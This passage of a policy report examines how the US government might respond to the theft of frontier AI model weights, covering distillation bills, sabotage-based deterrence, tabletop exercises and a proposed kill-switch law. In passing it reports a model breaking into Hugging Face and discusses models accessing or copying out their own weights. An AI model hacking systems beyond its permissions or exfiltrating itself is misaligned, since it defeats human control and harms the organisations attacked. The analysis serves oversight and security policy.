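Despite its title, the bill as introduced would probably not apply to someone who copied the weights. Its opening statement mentions the unauthorised acquisition of weights, but its penalties depend on a "model extraction attack", which means extracting a model's capabilities to build or improve "another AI model" through queries that get around access controls, use false credentials or break the owner's terms. A spy who copies the weights and runs the same model hasn't used queries to extract it and isn't building another one. If the thief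 later used the stolen copy to train a new model, the definition might apply, though a court would have to read it somewhat broadly.

The bill's deadlines are also too long for this purpose. Officials would have 180 days to assess who was carrying out attacks and 210 days to decide on additions to the Entity List, but a stolen model might keep its advantage for only five months to a year.

The Senate's BLADE Act is stricter. According to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026), two Republicans and two Democrats introduced it, and it would have the Commerce and Treasury departments penalise every organisation on its list. The third bill, described in Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), would help companies defend themselves and doesn't seem to punish anyone.

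The November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China devotes about one of its 50 pages to imposing penalties. Its foreword is about proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, which are used for distillation. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations, such as barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. A Chinese company would lose customers under these measures whether it had distilled its model, stolen it or built it honestly.

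The 2022 act already covers stolen weights as trade secrets, so it matters less than one might expect that Congress has left them out. The president has the legal power to act on a theft of weights and would mainly need the will to use it. The law on distillation is less clear. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that existing laws probably can't deal with it, but also that the House bill defines extraction too broadly because it relies on companies' terms of service. IAPS suggests using the 2022 act against distillers too.

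### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a much harsher kind of pressure, arguing that states can deter one another by being able to wreck each other's AI projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI.

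*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states have a strong reason to stop any rival from getting far ahead in AI. The leading state might use its AI to dominate the others, or might lose control of it, and either would endanger them. They also have the means to stop it, because frontier AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide and easy to damage. They could begin by spying, then secretly sabotage a training run, and in the extreme case attack a power plant or the data centre itself. If every state knows this, none should try to race ahead. To keep the arrangement stable, the paper recommends that states make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centres away from cities.

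For stolen weights, the threat would be that the United States will sabotage any large project that uses them. This could matter to a foreign company that wanted to speed up its own research by running the stolen model on tens of thousands of chips, but it could not work against an intelligence service that ran one copy on two servers in a basement. *Superintelligence Strategy* mostly relies on better security to protect weights, rather than on retaliation after a theft.

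*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes this kind of retaliation failing. In early 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2, the best model of the invented American company OpenBrain. A monitoring system detects the unusual transfer, and OpenBrain tells the White House. The president adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, the Chinese company that receives the model. The attacks do little serious damage because China has already moved much of its computing power to a heavily guarded site and cut its outside connections. Both countries move forces around Taiwan, and DeepCent starts working with the stolen model.

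The story draws on war games and trends in AI. It can't prove that sabotage would fail, but it does make the problem concrete. The American attack comes after the theft, so China has had good reason to prepare for it. The story also favors the defenders, who learn of the theft almost at once instead of three weeks later.

Three objections to such threats seem serious to different degrees.

Identifying the thief is the smallest obstacle to retaliation. Retaliating against the wrong country would be a disaster, but investigators have often identified state hackers with high confidence within months, and a president could wait for that. During those months, however, the thief could copy the model and protect its data centres.

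Escalation is a worse problem, because China and Russia have nuclear weapons and either might treat an attack on a data centre as an attack on its territory. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made a similar criticism of MAIM in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), arguing that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is flawed because sabotage might not succeed or stay limited. Other countries could also sabotage American data centres, and the United States has the most to lose if sabotage becomes normal because its data centres are the largest.

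The strongest objection to threatening a government's data centres is that the threat would come too late. Before a theft, the government could comply by doing nothing, which is easy and can be done without losing face. After a theft, it would have to admit what it did, surrender something valuable and somehow prove that it had kept no copy. If it can't prove this, complying won't protect it from punishment, so it may as well keep the model.

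### What could pressure achieve?

Getting the weights back is nearly hopeless. American negotiators might still ask the government to delete the files as part of a larger deal, but they shouldn't give up anything important for a promise that nobody can check.

Pressure to limit how a government uses the model is more promising where outsiders can see the result. The United States could warn the government not to let its companies sell the model, not to publish it and not to use it against hospitals or power stations. American agencies would have some chance of noticing if the government broke any of these conditions, and each could carry a penalty. A government that wanted to keep a secret advantage might accept the first two without much pressure. Pressure is unlikely to stop its analysts and hackers from using the model quietly. The United States couldn't see them doing it, and would probably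 do the same with a stolen Chinese model.

Deterring the next theft is the most realistic aim, but it could require very large penalties. Suppose a government values a stolen model at $300 million, about what it might cost to train one. It expects a 50% chance that Washington will identify it and, if so, a 50% chance that Washington will impose a serious penalty. The overall chance of punishment is then one in four, so the penalty would have to exceed $1.2 billion to deter the theft. If both chances rose to 80%, a penalty of about $470 million would be enough. A model with military uses could be worth many times more than it cost to train, and deterring its theft would require a larger penalty.

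A government deciding in December 2026 whether to steal a model would notice that the 2022 act went unused for three years, that its second use took nearly 34 months, and that Washington spared DeepSeek to protect a trade truce. It would probably conclude that the theft was worth the risk. Quick sanctions against whoever received the first stolen model might deter it from stealing a second, even if they had no effect on the copy it already held.

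## Would a named lead agency or a prepared plan change the outcome?

A named lead agency and a prepared plan could save the government several days in responding to a theft, but neither would get the weights back. They might be most valuable before a theft. If American spies learned that a foreign service was about to steal a model, a plan could get the warning to the developer in time for it to disconnect its servers.

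### The scenario Wasil and colleagues studied

The 2024 paper by Wasil and colleagues seems to be the only detailed public study of this kind of theft. In their scenario, an American developer has a model that speeds up AI research about tenfold. The developer doesn't trust the model's safeguards, so it plans to stop work for at least a few months to improve them. Intelligence agencies pick up signs that foreign states know about the model and may try to steal it. While people are still discussing what to do, a foreign power copies the weights, probably with an insider's help. It uses the model to build stronger ones, and then either loses control of them or attacks other countries with them.

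The paper also lists steps for the first 48 hours after a developer loses control of its own model: halt development, secure the weights, and bring AI and national security experts together. It has no such list for theft. Wasil and colleagues concluded that the government would have few options after a theft, apart perhaps from coordinating with everyone who held the weights, and that it should focus mostly on prevention. Their suggestions include locking down the data centre, disrupting the suspected attacker's hackers before they can steal the weights, and moving the most dangerous research into a national laboratory with military-grade security.

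This is a thought experiment about an extremely dangerous model, and nobody played the government's side. The conclusion is right about the stolen copy but too pessimistic about the harm from a less extreme model. If the main danger were hacking, officials would still have months of useful work getting software flaws fixed.

By December 2026 the government had adopted parts of the paper's advice, though not necessarily because of the paper:

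| Recommendation | Closest thing by December 2026 | What is still missing in public |
|---|---|---|
| A hotline staffed by people trained in AI emergencies | FBI and CISA reporting channels; an early warning system that the Super Intelligence Force plans | Any sign that AI specialists answer the calls |
| Government auditors inside AI companies | Outside safety auditors, whom companies are due to hire by the end of the month | Government inspectors |
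| An AI emergency unit | The Super Intelligence Force | An assignment to deal with stolen weights |
| Plans for particular emergencies | A CISA playbook for sharing information about AI incidents | A plan for stolen weights |
| Regular drills | Two CISA exercises in 2024, the first held before the paper came out | A drill on stolen weights |
| Clearer agency roles | A definition of "AI incident response" in Trump's June memorandum | A named lead |

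The memorandum's classified annex may fill some of these gaps. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, points out that "reporting is not response", and judging by what is public, lawmakers seem to have made more progress on reporting than on what happens after a report.

### Who would do the work?

A plan also needs people who understand frontier models. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report by LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, lists the theft of a frontier model's weights among the crises in which officials would need outside experts within days or weeks. Most such experts work for AI companies, universities and nonprofits, and even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months. In the example, an expert whom an agency began hiring on day 21 would start work between about day 111 and day 201, by which time comparable models might be free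 to download.

Security clearances add to the delay. A secret clearance typically takes several months, and a top secret one with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year. Many AI experts in America aren't citizens and can't get either. Others own shares in AI companies, which creates a conflict of interest. One scheme for borrowing staff from other organisations also excludes for-profit companies.

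The report's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps of experts who already have clearances, train together and can join the government for short periods in a crisis. A more modest one is to keep contractors on retainer. After a theft, these experts could test how dangerous the model was and compare it with suspicious foreign models. The developer's engineers would know the model better, but their employer might prefer a reassuring answer, so officials may need the experts' independent opinion more than the extra staff.

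*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), published the same month by the think tank CNAS, recommends making the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the permanent lead for coordinating work on AI risks across the government. It also calls for contingency plans, regular exercises and a way to review incidents afterwards. CNAS reasoned that AI companies have most of the technical knowledge but lack the national security expertise and commercial incentives to manage these risks alone. The reviews would address a gap left in early 2025, when the administration dismissed the members of the federal board that had investigated the theft of Microsoft's signing key.

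Mitch and colleagues at RAND also recommended a single point of contact, but for a different job, as the federal liaison for AI developers. They had examined seven existing security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and interviewed government, AI and cybersecurity experts, some of whom complained that the number of agency contacts was confusing. They thought CISA or the NSA might handle intelligence better than CAISI. They also proposed that government hackers test developers' defences and that existing federal screening programmes help vet staff. Trump's June memorandum allows for much of this at willing companies.

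They expected voluntary help to improve security only in certain areas and only at companies that took part. They thought a law that set security standards and backed them with inspections and penalties would protect best against foreign states, but would also cost the industry the most.

### What have exercises tested?

No published exercise seems to have focused on stolen weights. The federal government held its first exercise with industry on AI security incidents on June 13, 2024. According to CISA, more than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a cyber incident involving an AI system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that participants said such an attack would need a different playbook from a typical hack.

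A second exercise tested a draft of that playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*. The final version has one checklist for reporting ongoing attacks and another for new vulnerabilities (Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025)). The checklists would help the developer in the example describe the break-in, but they don't specify who decides what to do about the stolen copy. CISA has published the goals of both exercises but apparently not the players' decisions or mistakes.

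RAND runs exercises in which players act as the cabinet-level committee of the National Security Council and recommend a response to the president. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes one in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. Players wanted "very different and mutually incompatible responses" depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A lead agency could have chaired the discussion but could not have resolved it, because the players disagreed about who was responsible for the attack.

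The exercise that most resembles a theft took place in Europe. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing. In the first round, officials have some leverage because they can pressure the developer. They lose it in the second, when an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appears. A theft would leave officials in much the same position, since they could give the developer orders but the thief would have its own copy. The players also struggled to agree on when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis.

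### Three ways to prepare

#### Name a lead for AI emergencies

The case for a lead agency is that nobody seems responsible for preparing decisions about the stolen copy. A standing lead could draw up options before a theft, keep track of the copy after the FBI and CISA finish at the developer's offices, and give companies one number to call.

But a lead would not gain other agencies' powers unless Congress changed the law, which would be a particular problem for CAISI. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* notes that companies may be more willing to report to CAISI's predecessor because its parent agency isn't a regulator. For the same reason, CAISI would have little authority over the FBI or the NSA. A more powerful lead, such as the Director of National Intelligence, might get agencies to cooperate faster but make companies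 more reluctant to report.

#### Add a plan to the existing cyber arrangements

The theft in the example begins as a break-in, which the FBI and CISA have long experience handling. Officials could write an annex on stolen weights in a few weeks, whereas a new agency would need staff, money and time to earn companies' trust.

The Federation of American Scientists also prefers to divide the work by expertise. Under its plan, BIS would collect reports of dangerous new AI abilities, on an initial budget of $8 million a year, and pass them to whichever agency knew most about the danger. CISA might lead on hacking and the Energy Department on nuclear weapons, while the White House would take over in the most serious cases. The plan covers newly discovered abilities, but officials could divide the work the same way to deal with what a stolen model can do.

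Naming a single lead agency is difficult because a frontier model may be dangerous in several ways, which would put several agencies in the lead at once. The government has not finalized an update to its 2016 cyber plan, and it could neglect an annex just as easily.

#### Spend on prevention

If a theft fails, there is no stolen copy to find. Good security also works against spies, criminals and activists, even if the developer doesn't know which of them will try to steal the weights.

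But prevention may not be enough. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites RAND's finding that even large investments in security may not stop the best-resourced states. It argues for requiring government approval before a company trains a frontier model, which would presumably let officials turn down a developer with weak security. The United States has no such requirement, so prevention depends largely on what companies choose to spend on security.

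Realistic tests would show whether the spending was effective. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the government pay expert teams to attack frontier companies' systems regularly, starting with a small pilot and keeping the results classified. The proposal addresses secret tampering with models, but a tamperer would first have to get in the same way a thief would, through the network, a stolen password or an insider.

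#### How the three fit together

Prevention deserves most of the money, but a plan is still worth having. Suppose, using invented numbers, that better security would halve the chance of a theft and a plan would reduce the harm from a theft by 10%. Security alone would cut the expected harm by 50%, and adding the plan would raise that to 55%. Even that small gain could justify a plan, because writing and rehearsing one would take a few officials' time, while serious security means rebuilding data centres.

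The government could also combine a lead with a plan. An annex to the cyber plan could name one White House official to prepare options and track the stolen copy. This would address most of the weaknesses of the current arrangements without creating a new agency.

### What could a plan settle in advance?

The easiest decision is whom to call. A plan could give developers a single phone number that is staffed day and night, and require whoever answers to alert the FBI, CISA and the NSA within an hour. Wasil and colleagues suggested simple flowcharts with contact details for officials, AI companies and the firms that supply computing power.

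A plan could also settle who may see classified leads. Mitch and colleagues described two ways to share them. One is through company staff with security clearances, who can see more but need access to a secure room and can't tell most of their colleagues what they learn. The other is a "tearline", a declassified summary that leaves out the source. If the NSA had seen the stolen files moving through a particular server, a tearline could give the server's address to the engineers who search the logs. Developers would do best with both, and they would need to apply for the clearances long before a theft.

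Deciding when to warn the public is harder. Officials could agree in advance on triggers, such as the weights appearing online or good evidence that someone had used them in an attack. They could also decide who may keep a warning private while investigators watch the intruder. The triggers would not help much if the evidence was ambiguous, which is when officials are most likely to disagree.

Finally, someone has to decide whether people should keep using the original model. A thief with the weights can search in private for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, and those prompts would probably also work on the developer's copies. A federal agency that uses the model to read sensitive email might want to stop, while companies that use it to find software flaws would want to continue. The plan could specify who decides for federal agencies and which uses should end first, but it could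 not give officials the legal power to switch off a private company's service.

Nobody can know in advance who the thief will be or how good the evidence will be. A plan can list the options for sabotage and sanctions, along with the risks of each, but the president would still have to choose among them.

### Why a "kill switch" would not reach the stolen copy

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would let the government shut down a company's model. Only days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its model had broken into Hugging Face (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*).

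The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require developers to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down entirely. It covers models that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to use these controls and, if it disobeyed, it could face fines of up to $20 million a day. The company could go to court or ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking would not suspend the order.

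The bill's list of covered incidents includes a model gaining access to its own weights without permission, but not a person stealing the weights. Like California's reporting law, the bill therefore deals more directly with a model escaping human control than with espionage.

Adding theft to the list would not solve the problem, because an order binds only the company that sells the model. A foreign intelligence service would ignore it. The controls work on servers and accounts that the developer manages, and the stolen copy does not use them. The developer also cannot build a dependable off switch into the weights, because the thief chooses the program that runs them.

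An order to shut down the original model could even help the thief. Suppose the intelligence service used the stolen copy to attack a power grid and caused $100 million in damage. Under the bill, damage on that scale is a covered incident if the model's conduct was "unintended by a developer or operator". The developer surely didn't intend the attack, so the Secretary could arguably order it to shut down the original. The attackers would still have their copy, but defenders would lose the model best suited to finding the flaws that copy was exploiting. The bill's requirement that orders be proportionate should discourage such an order, and a good plan would rule it out.

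In August Lieu urged Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year because of unauthorised hacking by "advanced closed-weight models" (Congressman Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). It does not appear to have passed by early December. The bill would be most useful if a model were copying out its own weights, because an order could stop the original from making more copies, though copies already on someone else's servers would keep running.
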